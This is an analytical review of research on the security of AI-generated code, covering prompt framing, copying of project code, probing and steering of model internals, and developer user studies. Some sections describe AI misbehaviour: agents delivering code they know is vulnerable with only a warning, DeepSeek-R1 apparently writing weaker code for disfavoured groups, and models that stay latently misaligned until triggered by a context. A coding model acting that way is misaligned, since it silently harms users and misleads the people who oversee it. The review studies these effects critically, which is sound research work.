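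The production wording reduced failures by 57%, from 54 to 23. It worked about as well as explicit security instructions, although it did not mention any specific weakness or defence. Even if the three repeats of each target carried no more information than a single run, the 14.8-point drop in the failure rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

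Terra avoided knowledge defects in 72 of 90 baseline runs, and the production wording cut the failures from 18 to 7. Failures on hidden security rules alone fell from 16 of 66 to 4 of 66. The wording contains no security rule that Terra could have learned from, so Terra must already have known how to avoid most of these flaws. The agents behind the original applications ran on other models, so these results don't show what those agents knew.

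The 57% is a net figure. The wording may have prevented more than 31 failures while causing a few new ones. For example, flaws that came from insecure instructions rose from 1 to 3 of 12 runs. The 23 remaining failures also do not prove inability, so it would be wrong to read the figure as 57% framing and 43% inability.

A more serious gap is that Deng and colleagues report no functional tests for the replays, so an agent that left out a risky feature, or built one that didn't work, would count as having avoided the flaw. They also looked only for the target vulnerability, and the code may have contained others. The result is good evidence that Terra could avoid these particular flaws, but weaker evidence that it could write secure code that works.

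Asking for production-ready code may do little in other settings. Blain and Noiseux's security prompt included this request and barely helped the older models they tested, though many of their tasks were low-level problems with memory and arithmetic.

### A stronger model and repeated runs

Failures fell from 83 with Luna to 54 with Terra, as expected if greater skill helps. Sol failed as often as Terra overall. It had fewer objective defects but more of the other two kinds, though these differences may be chance because the groups were small. If inability had caused most of Terra's failures, the more capable Sol should have done better, so the result fits a default tendency that both models share. Deng and colleagues did not run Sol with the production wording, which would have shown whether it too could avoid these flaws.

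The repeated runs give further evidence of ability. In 123 of the 560 combinations of target and configuration (22%), the agent avoided the flaw in at least one of the three runs and introduced it in at least one other, although the prompt and other conditions were identical.

If all 1,680 runs had had the same chance p of failing, a fraction 3p(1 − p) of the combinations would have been mixed. At the overall failure rate of 25.8%, that is 57%. The actual figure is far lower, so the outcome depended heavily on the particular task and configuration. Three runs per combination also miss some of the variation, because a task with a 20% chance of producing the flaw will give three clean runs about half the time.

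The breakdown by failure mode is based on very small samples, with only four targets each, or 12 runs per configuration, for two of the modes. The researchers also wrote the prompts and tried only one version of each strategy, so the effect of "ready for production" may not hold for similar phrases. Their judgement of what counted as a "similar" vulnerability could have shifted if they knew which prompt had produced the code. All the models came from one family, GPT-5.6.

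### Detailed prompts

The professional prompt raised the failure rate from 25.7% to 45.7%. Based on the agents' records, Deng and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the prompt's detailed technical instructions literally and used less judgement of their own.

It is doubtful whether this counts as framing. All the prompts asked for the same functionality, but an instruction about how to build a feature can rule out the secure way of building it. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) reports a similar result for browser extensions. Its short prompts described what each extension should do. When the researchers added details of how the original extensions worked or which browser functions they used, vulnerability rates rose for most models, in some cases to 60% or more. The original extensions were vulnerable, so describing their design may have passed on the flaw.

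Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, found the opposite, that vaguer prompts lead to less secure code. They wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks, from an expert's precise specification to a novice's rough and sometimes contradictory request. None mentioned security or told the model how to implement anything. For example, a prompt could ask for bold text but could not name the HTML tag.

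The findings are compatible if detail about *what* the code should do helps and detail about *how* to do it can hurt. But the precise specifications may have helped because they supplied some security knowledge without mentioning security. The vaguer versions left out details such as input validation, which is often part of the defence.

### Copying the surrounding code

The code already in a project can influence an agent more than any phrase in the request. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known memory flaw and asked an agent to write it again. They made two versions of each of 20 such tasks, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check and one in which it did not.

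GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the known attack in 91% of runs when the surrounding code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points. An instruction to follow the project's code style widened the gap for every model, reaching 55 points for Sol. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Sol succeeded 91% of the time in the secure version of the project, so inability to write the code can't explain most of its failures in the insecure version. The gap is not purely a framing effect, though, because the secure version also showed the agent what the missing check looks like. A second experiment by Sun and colleagues better separates framing from this added information. Agents built 96 web applications, either alone or in a project with unrelated finished applications. Compared with building alone,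 the rate of secure, working applications fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the finished applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure. Only the drop is clearly a framing effect, because the insecure applications took away no information that the agent had when working alone.

The effect may have been so much smaller because the agents did not need those neighbours for their task. Neighbours with weaknesses that could not occur in the requested application made little consistent difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than written less secure code in general. Yu and colleagues found the same tendency when they added one piece of insecure code to a context that already contained the right safeguard. The share of working but exploitable answers rose by 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 for irrelevant code of the same length.

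### Recognising a risk without acting on it

In 90 of the 434 failed replay runs (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the security risk but still delivered the vulnerable code, often with a comment, warning or recommendation instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues call this the awareness-action gap.

The agent may have prioritised finishing the feature, treated the decision as the user's, or lacked the skill to implement the defence. Some of the cases may also be reasonable. The professional prompt accounts for 96 of the 434 failures, and if its instructions called for an insecure design, following them with a warning is at least defensible. Deng and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 cases came from each configuration.

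In the other 344 failed runs, the agent did not mention the risk but may still have been able to recognise it. Sun and colleagues tested this with agents that had written vulnerable C and C++ code, asking in one copy of the conversation whether the new code contained any bugs. The three agents they questioned identified the exact flaw in 64% to 76% of cases, but agents had rarely warned about it when handing over the work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Opus 5 for 5.9%, and the other three models for none.

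This test is stricter than the self-review experiment by Blain and Noiseux, because an agent had to name the particular flaw and got no credit for a general verdict of "vulnerable". It does not show whether the agents could have fixed the flaws they found. In a separate copy of the conversation, Sun and colleagues asked the agent why it had written the code that way, and in about three-quarters of cases it cited similar vulnerable code in the project. A model's explanation of its own output is not always reliable, but the experiment supports this one, because changing the similar code in the project changed the output.

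The instruction to "review your changes" prevented only four of 54 failures in the replay experiment, even though agents are good at finding flaws in their own code. The timing may partly explain this. Sun and colleagues asked about bugs after the code was finished, while the review instruction in the replay experiment was part of the original request, so an agent could satisfy it by checking that the feature worked. The models and the flaws also differed.

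### Political context and DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested context that, unlike "ready for production", has no bearing on the task. Researchers gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, each under 121 versions of a system prompt. The plain version described a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a phrase such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement banned in China. The researchers ran each combination of task and prompt five times, which produced 30,250 responses, and used a language model to score how vulnerable the code was.

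The plain prompt led to vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the assistant was working "for an industrial control system based in Tibet", the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this increase of 8.2 percentage points as almost 50%, though the relative increase is 43%. It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

The Tibet comparison changes both the industrial control system and the place. CrowdStrike also tested each kind of phrase separately but published only the combined rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase comes from Tibet. The rate for each version of the prompt is based on 250 responses. A gap of 8.2 points between two groups of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so with 120 versions compared with the plain prompt, a few such gaps would be unsurprising. A consistent pattern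 across several political phrases is better evidence than this single pair. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives the rate for standard requests as about 23%, so the baseline is somewhat uncertain.

The scoring is another reason for doubt. The model that judged the code agreed with a human on about 91% of 85 sampled responses. Errors equally common across all prompts would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. But if the political phrase also appeared in the code or its comments, it could have influenced the judge.

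If the effect is real, its cause is unknown. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage such code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour has unintended effects on others. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions might have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then made its code worse when those names appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) offers indirect support. Models trained partly on insecure code, including a later DeepSeek model, seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a system prompt resembled the coding context of their training. A few words of context can therefore bring out behaviour that is otherwise absent. However, in that experiment training on insecure code led to harmful answers, whereas CrowdStrike's hypothesis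 is that political training led to insecure code.

A simpler possibility is that training a model to refuse requests for some groups also lowers the quality of the help it does give them. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for the Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for the Islamic State militant group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Since many governments and AI companies object to that group, the effect may extend beyond topics that are sensitive in China. Unusual context could also distract the model and make its code worse in general. Comparing the share of working code across the prompts, and including equally unusual but harmless phrases, would help distinguish these explanations.

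Irrelevant context does not always affect the security of the code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user and found no systematic pattern in security findings. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the analyser reported between 34 and 71 issues per description, compared with 48 for a neutral prompt. Almost all the issues were low severity, so the test provides little evidence about serious flaws.

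### When sensitivity to framing is a propensity

The effect of framing is part of a model's propensity, because a phrase can only change the output if the model tends to respond to it. Suppose one model writes a login function securely 60% of the time however a developer words the request. Another does so 90% of the time when the request mentions production and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Both average 60% over the two wordings, but the second model has an additional tendency to write more or less secure code depending on the wording.

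An evaluator can estimate this sensitivity by sending a model many prompts that request the same function. The observed rates will vary partly by chance, so the variance due to wording is roughly

V = variance of the observed rates − average of s(x)(1 − s(x))/n,

where n is the number of answers per prompt. For the second model, the true variance between the two wordings is 0.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 answers per prompt, chance adds only about 0.0015. With three answers, as in the replay experiment, it adds about 0.05, so three runs are too few to measure sensitivity on a single task.

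It makes sense to call this sensitivity a propensity if it recurs on new tasks and if models given the same prompts differ in it. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) provides some evidence that models differ. A system prompt that only described a librarian led one leading model to hedge and decline to write code, while a comparable model from another company hardly reacted.

Sensitivity to context can be useful. A model that adds monitoring and backups when told that an application is going into production is using relevant information. It is a fault, though, if the model leaves out a parameterised query whenever nobody mentions production. Copying a project's conventions also usually makes an agent more useful, but whether the new code is secure depends on the code the agent copies. In an insecure project, a developer can reduce the risk by fixing the old code first, but the next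 insecure project will carry the same risk until the model's developer changes the agent's tendency to copy.

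## Evidence from token probabilities and internal activations

The experiments so far changed the prompt and then tested the code. With access to a model's internals, researchers can also examine how close it came to writing something else. Suppose a model joins user input into the SQL string in all 100 answers to the login request. It may have assigned the parameterised query almost no probability, or assigned it 45% each time and always chosen the more likely option. The code is the same in both cases, but the second suggests that the model can write the parameterised query and defaults to the insecure one.

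### Probabilities and activations

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it picks one. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}).

In the login query, a quotation mark after `name = ` leads to the joined version, and a question mark leads to the parameterised one. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, software that always takes the most likely token (temperature zero) writes the joined version every time.

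To calculate these probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token in each. Activations may contain information that never appears in the output. Researchers can test for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from activations alone, such as whether the code will be secure. They can also test whether changing the activations changes the code by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. The steering vector is usually the average activation over secure examples minus the average over insecure ones.

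Companies rarely give outsiders access to the token probabilities and internal activations of their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 16 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much larger models that most developers use.

### Probabilities of vulnerable and patched code

Melo, Reis and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, a paper for the 2026 software-testing conference ICST, compared code from before and after real security fixes. Their pairs cover 2,422 vulnerabilities of 25 types. The six models, from the CodeLlama, StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder and Mellum families, had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They wrote no code in this study. The researchers measured how probable each model found the two versions, using three measures:

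- the total log probability, which is the sum of log P over all tokens
- perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log P), which is lower when the average token is easier to predict
- entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

A model counted as aligned with security on a pair only if none of the three measures favoured the vulnerable version. About 8% of pairs met this criterion, hence the paper's headline claim that models favour insecure code in 92% of cases.

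The headline overstates the result, because a model with no preference would also fail this test most of the time. If the three measures were independent coin flips, at least one would favour the vulnerable version in 87.5% of pairs, or in 75% if perplexity and entropy always agreed. Perplexity and entropy each favoured the patched version in about three-quarters of pairs, while total probability favoured it in only about 16%.

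Length probably explains much of this disagreement. Each additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1, and the patched versions were 71 to 136 tokens longer on average, depending on the model. Suppose the vulnerable version has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1, and the patched one has 171 tokens averaging −0.8. The patched code is easier to predict token by token, but its total log probability is lower, at about −137 compared with −100 for the vulnerable code.

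Melo and colleagues argue against this explanation because the number of extra tokens barely correlated with the outcome (r = −0.08 for CodeLlama 7B). But that only tests whether longer additions do worse than shorter ones, and the correlation could be weak even if adding a line or two were usually enough to reverse the ranking. Comparing pairs of equal length would be a better test. The paper's own example, a fix to the Python library NumPy that moves a bounds check ahead of the code it protects, is such a pair. The published scores imply about 187 tokens for each version, and DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version about 135 times the probability of the safe one. Length therefore can't explain every case, but a single pair doesn't show how common such cases are.

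Familiarity could also affect the results, since vulnerable code may have circulated for years before anyone fixed it. If so, perplexity should also be lower for the vulnerable version. The patched version may even be more familiar, because code collected after a fix mostly contains the repaired file. The fixes date from 1999 to 2022, before the release of any of the six models, so the models could have seen both versions in training. Repeating the comparison with fixes made after training would reduce this problem, and splitting the results by date would show whether older coding styles affect them.

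Even a reliable difference in total probability would not show which version a model writes. The paper assumes that at temperature zero the model produces the version with the higher total, but the software picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the secure version starts with a token of probability 0.6 and continues with 20 tokens of probability 0.9, while the vulnerable version starts with a token of probability 0.4 and continues with five tokens of probability 0.9. The secure version has a total of 0.07 and the vulnerable one 0.24, yet at temperature zero the model writes the secure version because its first token is more probable. The study is therefore better evidence that patched code is predictable to these models than that they tend to write vulnerable code.

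### Typos that remove a safeguard

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (May 2026) tested the code that models write when a prompt contains a small error. The researchers edited prompts from CWEval, the benchmark with paired functional and security tests, one token at a time. They replaced one character with a random letter, replaced three characters, or swapped the whole token for a similar one. They made six variants of each type of edit, giving 18 edited versions per token. The main experiment used CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B.

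On the original prompts, the secure-and-working rate ranged from 10% for CodeLlama in C to 56% for Qwen3-Coder in Python. On average, the edits lowered this rate, and Qwen3-Coder was the least affected. In Python, edits could change the outcome of many tasks, but only a small share of the edits to each task did so. Fewer tasks were affected in Go, but many different edits changed their outcomes. Edits near the middle of a prompt lowered the rate most, and at most positions only a few of the 18 edits had any effect.

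Chance explains few of these changes, because the models ran at temperature zero. Three runs of each original prompt gave different results in only 2 of 324 cases. Significant effects also appeared at a higher temperature, with ten answers per prompt.

In one task, DeepSeek-Coder had to unpack an archive into a folder. With the original prompt, it checked that no file would end up outside the folder. When a typo changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", it left the check out. The model could write the check, and the typo did not change the requested function, so this is an effect of framing. The cause is less clear in a C++ task, where Qwen3-Coder began inserting user input directly into a shell command after "path" became "LotY". The researchers suggest that the edit removed a cue that the input was untrusted, but the edited prompt still described the directory as "user-provided".

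### What the probes detect

The researchers then trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its code would be both secure and working. Each probe used one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt and covered one task for one model. They left out tasks where fewer than 10% of edits changed the outcome. The average AUROC was about 0.70, where random guessing would score 0.5.

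Results averaged 0.753 for nine input-handling flaws, such as SQL injection (0.780), and 0.674 for nine flaws that depend on one setting or algorithm, such as a weak encryption key. The researchers suggest that a model determines a function's structure early, including whether it will have a validation step, but chooses a setting only when it reaches the line containing it. Probing the activations during generation would test this.

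These probes may not be detecting knowledge of a flaw. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work did about as well, with averages of 0.731 for input handling and 0.675 for settings. Both kinds may have detected that a typo had disrupted the request. The researchers also set aside a fifth of the edits for testing, so the training data usually contained other edits at the same token as a test edit. A probe could therefore have learned which parts of a prompt are sensitive to edits.

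A better control would train the probe only on prompts that led to working code, so that it had only security to predict. It would then test the probe on edits to other parts of the prompt and on other tasks with the same weakness. If the probe still did better than a classifier given only the prompt's text, knowledge of the flaw would be a more plausible explanation.

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) studied whether Llama 3.1 8B uses that information. Its probes distinguished safe from vulnerable answers with 71% to 87% accuracy across five weaknesses. They used activations averaged over the finished answer, so their accuracy could come from function names typical of safe or vulnerable code.

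The researchers also trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. For each weakness, they switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. A head's probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its effect, and the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th in probe accuracy, depending on the weakness. Therefore, the fact that a probe can detect a flaw from an activation is poor evidence that the activation affects the code.

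### Steering towards secure code

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, an early attempt to control code security from inside the model without changing its weights. SVEN uses two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, which are short sequences of artificial activations that the model processes before the prompt. He and Vechev trained them on 803 pairs of functions from before and after security fixes, covering nine weaknesses. Training made the model favour the secure or vulnerable version of the changed lines, depending on the prefix, while keeping its predictions for the unchanged lines close to the original.

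Without a prefix, CodeGen 2.7B wrote secure code 59.1% of the time. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. These figures exclude duplicates and programs that did not compile, and the functional tests came from a separate benchmark, so the results don't measure how often the model wrote code that was both secure and working. A later re-evaluation casts doubt on the security gains.

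Keeping the weights frozen doesn't prove that SVEN only drew out an ability the model already had. A prefix holds nearly three million values, about 0.1% as many as the model, and could have learned to use parameterised queries from the 204 of 803 training pairs that involved SQL injection. According to He and Vechev, however, the effect extended to some weaknesses absent from the training data, which is more likely if the model could already write the defences.

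A model can learn much less from a single steering vector. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, showed models a secure and an insecure Python snippet, labelled A and B, and asked the models to choose one. They recorded the activations with each letter filled in as the answer. The steering vector v was the average difference in activations between the secure and insecure answers over 50 such questions. While the model wrote code, they added αv to the activations in one layer, where α = 1 steers towards security and α = −1 away from it.

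They tested six models on 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python:

| Model | Secure and working: away, none, towards | Insecure share of working code: none → towards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6%, 33.0%, 34.9% | 54.2% → 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6%, 49.7%, 52.9% | 38.5% → 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1%, 44.2%, 48.7% | 42.7% → 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 47.3%, 52.8%, 60.3% | 40.0% → 35.0% |
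| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9%, 42.1%, 48.2% | 42.6% → 37.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2%, 45.5%, 46.4% | 43.7% → 39.0% |

One vector cannot encode the right defence for each of dozens of weaknesses, and this one also helped on CWEval, which includes Go and JavaScript. The additional secure solutions therefore probably came from abilities the models already had. The gains are modest, though. Random vectors of the same size gave Llama 3.1 a secure-and-working rate of 49.0%, slightly below its unsteered rate, so the direction of the vector matters. But Llama 3.1 was the only model tested with random vectors, and most of its gain from steering came from producing working code more often, while the insecure share of that code hardly changed. Repeating the random-vector test on DeepSeek-Coder, where steering lowered the insecure share by five points, would be more informative.

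The paper also concludes that models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them. In its main example, activations pointed in the insecure direction at parts of a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The activations could be a reaction to a token the model had just written, so they need not mean that it detected the vulnerability beforehand. Stronger evidence would be a signal that appears before the model chooses MD5 and predicts that choice across many programs.

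Yan and Yao provide better evidence of existing ability, because they calculated their vectors from Llama's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and paired safe ones with vulnerable ones, so the model had already written both versions. They used outside tools only to check whether the answers were secure and correct. Steering the most influential attention heads towards security alone often broke the code, so they added a second vector, for correctness, at heads that affected whether the code worked.

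On 51 deserialization tasks, the two vectors lowered the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 0% and raised the share of working code from 58.8% to 94.1%. A prompt listing deserialization pitfalls lowered the vulnerability rate to 11.8%, but only 15.7% of the code worked. Testing with the prompt alone would have greatly underestimated the model's ability to write secure, working code.

The method did little for flaws in handling file paths. The vulnerability rate fell from 32.9% to 30.0%, and the share of working code fell from 72.9% to 61.4%. These results are also best cases, since the researchers chose the settings on the test tasks. With settings chosen on separate data, steering still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. The researchers used separate vectors for each weakness, and *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such steering transfers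 between types of vulnerability.

### Retraining a small set of neurons

*GoodVibe* (February 2026) changes only a small fraction of the model's weights. The researchers first asked a model to classify code as secure or insecure and calculated which neurons most affected its answers. They selected 50 neurons per layer, grouped similar neurons so that each group would change together, and trained them on examples of secure code. This adjusted about 1.9 million parameters on average in models with 4 to 14 billion.

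On test prompts with no added security instruction, the share of programs judged safe across six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. The judge was a small language model trained for the purpose. When GPT-5.2 judged the code instead, the gains were smaller, from 46.1% to 75.5% in C++ and from 66.7% to 71.5% in Java.

The paper argues that the models already have the capability and lack only security awareness. The Java results support this, since an instruction to write secure code raised the untrained models to 75.0%, almost as high as the retrained ones. In C++, the same instruction raised them only to 51.6%. Some of the remaining 36 points may reflect abilities that a short instruction didn't bring out, but the training could also have taught the models defences they didn't know.

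The choice of neurons doesn't settle the question either. Training randomly chosen neurons instead reduced the C++ result by 24% but kept more than half of the original gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from the training examples and did not depend on finding neurons already involved in security.

The safety scores also don't measure whether the programs followed the prompt. One prompt was to copy a string that "will cause a buffer overflow" into a ten-character array. The retrained model added a length check, which makes the program safer but prevents the requested overflow. Scores on separate reasoning and coding benchmarks fell by an average of only about one point, but those benchmarks did not test the programs that the judge scored.

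Researchers could test whether GoodVibe taught the models something new by giving the original models an oracle hint and many attempts at each C++ task, then running functional and security tests on every answer. If the original models solved nearly all the tasks that the retrained ones solve on the first attempt, the training mainly changed their default behavior. Tasks that only the retrained models could solve would suggest a new skill.

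## What user studies show when a developer works with the assistant

Most of the experiments so far tested code exactly as a model wrote it. In ordinary work, a developer writes the prompt, chooses among the suggestions, edits them and decides when the code is good enough. The security of the submitted code therefore depends on both the developer and the model.

Suppose 100 developers ask an assistant for the login function, and 60 receive a version that joins user input into the query. If the developers find and fix 30% of those flaws, 42 vulnerable functions remain. If their edits also remove the protection from 5% of the 40 secure versions, they submit 44 vulnerable functions in total. Developers in a hurry might fix only 5% of the flaws and remove the protection from 10% of the secure versions. They would submit 57 + 4 = 61 vulnerable functions, one more than the model wrote.

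In general, let v be the model's vulnerability rate, c the share of flaws the developers correct, and d the share of secure answers they spoil. The rate at submission is

v′ = v(1 − c) + (1 − v)d.

Developers also influence v through their prompts: the detailed professional prompt that Deng and colleagues tested, for example, made flaws more common.

To tell whether the assistant did harm, a researcher also needs u, the rate at which the same developers write vulnerable functions without it. If u is 50%, the careful developers do better with the assistant (44%), even though its raw answers are vulnerable more often than their own code, and the hurried developers do worse (61%). User studies estimate v′ − u by giving an assistant to some developers and not to others.

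### Two early experiments

The first two such experiments seemed to disagree. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, analysed the work of 47 people, of whom 85% were students and the rest professionals. They randomly gave 33 of them an assistant that ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The researchers scored five tasks:

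| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's phrase "significantly less secure" suggests. In a regression that pooled all the tasks and controlled for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant (95% CI for the odds ratio 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056), and the interval just includes no effect. No single-task difference remained significant in the regressions after correction for multiple tests.

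The SQL result is also inconsistent. The paper's text reports that 36% of assisted participants and 7% of unassisted participants wrote code open to SQL injection (p = 0.041). But its breakdown of the answers puts the unassisted figure at 21%, or 3 of 14 people, which matches the number of correct solutions in the text. With three people instead of one, the p-value rises to about 0.3.

Perry and colleagues also asked participants to rate how secure their answers were, and the assisted group gave higher average ratings on every task. Participants whose encryption code was insecure rated it 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without. One assisted participant received insecure code for signing a message, added a missing import, wrote tests to check that signing worked, and submitted the code. Only about 1% of all prompts mentioned security or safety.

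The second experiment found little difference between participants with and without the assistant. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 people, nearly all students, to complete a shopping-list program in C. Participants had two weeks to write 11 functions that add, remove, sort through and save items. A random half received suggestions in the editor from code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model. Three of the researchers then read all the code together without knowing who had used the assistant.

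Assisted participants averaged up to 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line of code. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted rate could be more than 10% higher than the unassisted rate. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). They chose the 10% tolerance in advance, but other papers sometimes cite it as a measured increase.

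Here too, the size of the difference depends on the denominator. The assisted group had 2.21 severe weaknesses per compiling function, slightly more than the unassisted group's 2.09. The difference in total severe weaknesses was larger, 451 against 290, mainly because the assisted group produced more functions that compiled, 204 against 139.

The researchers traced each weakness in the assisted group's code to its origin. Participants wrote 63% of the weaknesses themselves, and 36% came from accepted suggestions, some with edits. Participants also wrote 60% of the code, so neither source was clearly worse. The suggestions and the participants' own code also influenced each other. In one common bug, the code stored the address of an item's name without copying the name, so the program could later read memory it had already released. Of the 24 assisted participants with this bug, 17 first saw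 it in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it themselves, and the model later suggested it to five of them.

### Why the results differ

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In three of Perry and colleagues' tasks, security depends largely on one choice, such as which cipher to use or how to build a query. If the model makes the wrong choice and the developer accepts it, the answer is insecure. In the shopping-list program, every function needs several checks on memory and pointers, and almost everyone missed some. Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect on their only C task.

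The assistants also differed. Participants in the first experiment wrote requests in a separate window and copied code back, often whole functions, while those in the second saw short suggestions as they typed. A two-hour limit may also lead people to accept code that they would have time to check with a two-week deadline. The first experiment scored whole answers as secure or not, while the second counted weaknesses per line, a measure that can hide a few important mistakes among many minor ones.

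The findings also conflict less than they appear to. The first experiment had only 14 people without an assistant, and its interval includes a small effect or none. The second rules out a large increase in severe weaknesses, but only for one C program. Both used models that predate ChatGPT, so neither result is strong evidence about the assistants of 2026.

### Freelancers with and without Gemini

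*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 developers from the freelance platform Upwork. They lived in 42 countries and had an average of 6.5 years of development experience. One group used no AI, a second used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Everyone worked remotely in their usual environment and had two days to submit.

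The task was a small Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. All participants received instructions to pay attention to security. Two researchers reviewed the code for five protections, each worth one point, and confirmed their findings with two static analysers. The researchers scored only the 138 solutions that worked.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
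|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Working solutions | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average security score (0 to 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

In cross-site scripting, text that an attacker enters runs as code in another user's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

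Jost and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.077). The odds of passing a security check were 1.54 times as high with the paid version as without AI (p = 0.025, or 0.065 after adjustment for comparing three groups). The results are therefore compatible with a moderate benefit, and they show no sign that Gemini made the code less secure.

Leaving out broken solutions makes free Gemini look better. If broken solutions score zero, the averages become about 1.6 without AI, 1.6 with free Gemini and 2.1 with paid Gemini.

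The gains were largest for password storage and SQL injection, which have well-known standard defences. One participant remembered the wrong placeholder for an SQL parameter, and Gemini supplied the question mark that the database required. Another reported that Gemini's first version of the login stored passwords as plain text. Almost nobody in any group prevented cross-site request forgery, and only four participants mentioned taking measures against it. Developers who had neither AI nor a reminder about that attack omitted the protection about as often as those with Gemini.

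More programming experience did significantly raise the odds of passing a check. According to the results table, one standard deviation more experience, or about five years, multiplied the odds by 1.23. The text gives 1.43 but also describes the increase as 23%, so the lower figure is probably right. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, but their analysis does not test this directly because it does not examine whether Gemini helps inexperienced developers more than experienced ones. The estimated benefit of paid Gemini was larger than that of five more years of experience, though less certain.

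Developers with security experience scored slightly lower than those without it (1.95 against 2.20), but this difference could be due to chance. The experience results are also correlations, since researchers can't randomly assign experience.

The researchers excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished for breaking the rules about which tools to use, including 14 in the free group and seven in the group without AI. The remaining groups may therefore not have been comparable, even if the original groups were. Participants also reported their own tool use, which the researchers could not verify.

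### Copilot and security libraries

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional freelancers write two pieces of Java code whose main purpose was security. One opened an encrypted connection to a server, and the other used OAuth, a standard that lets an application read a user's Google data without learning the password. Security APIs are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption, and developers often configure them wrongly.

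Each participant did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The researchers randomized the order and which task each participant did with Copilot. Each task had 22 solutions written with Copilot and 22 written without AI. The researchers recorded participants' screens and told them that their solutions would be assessed for security.

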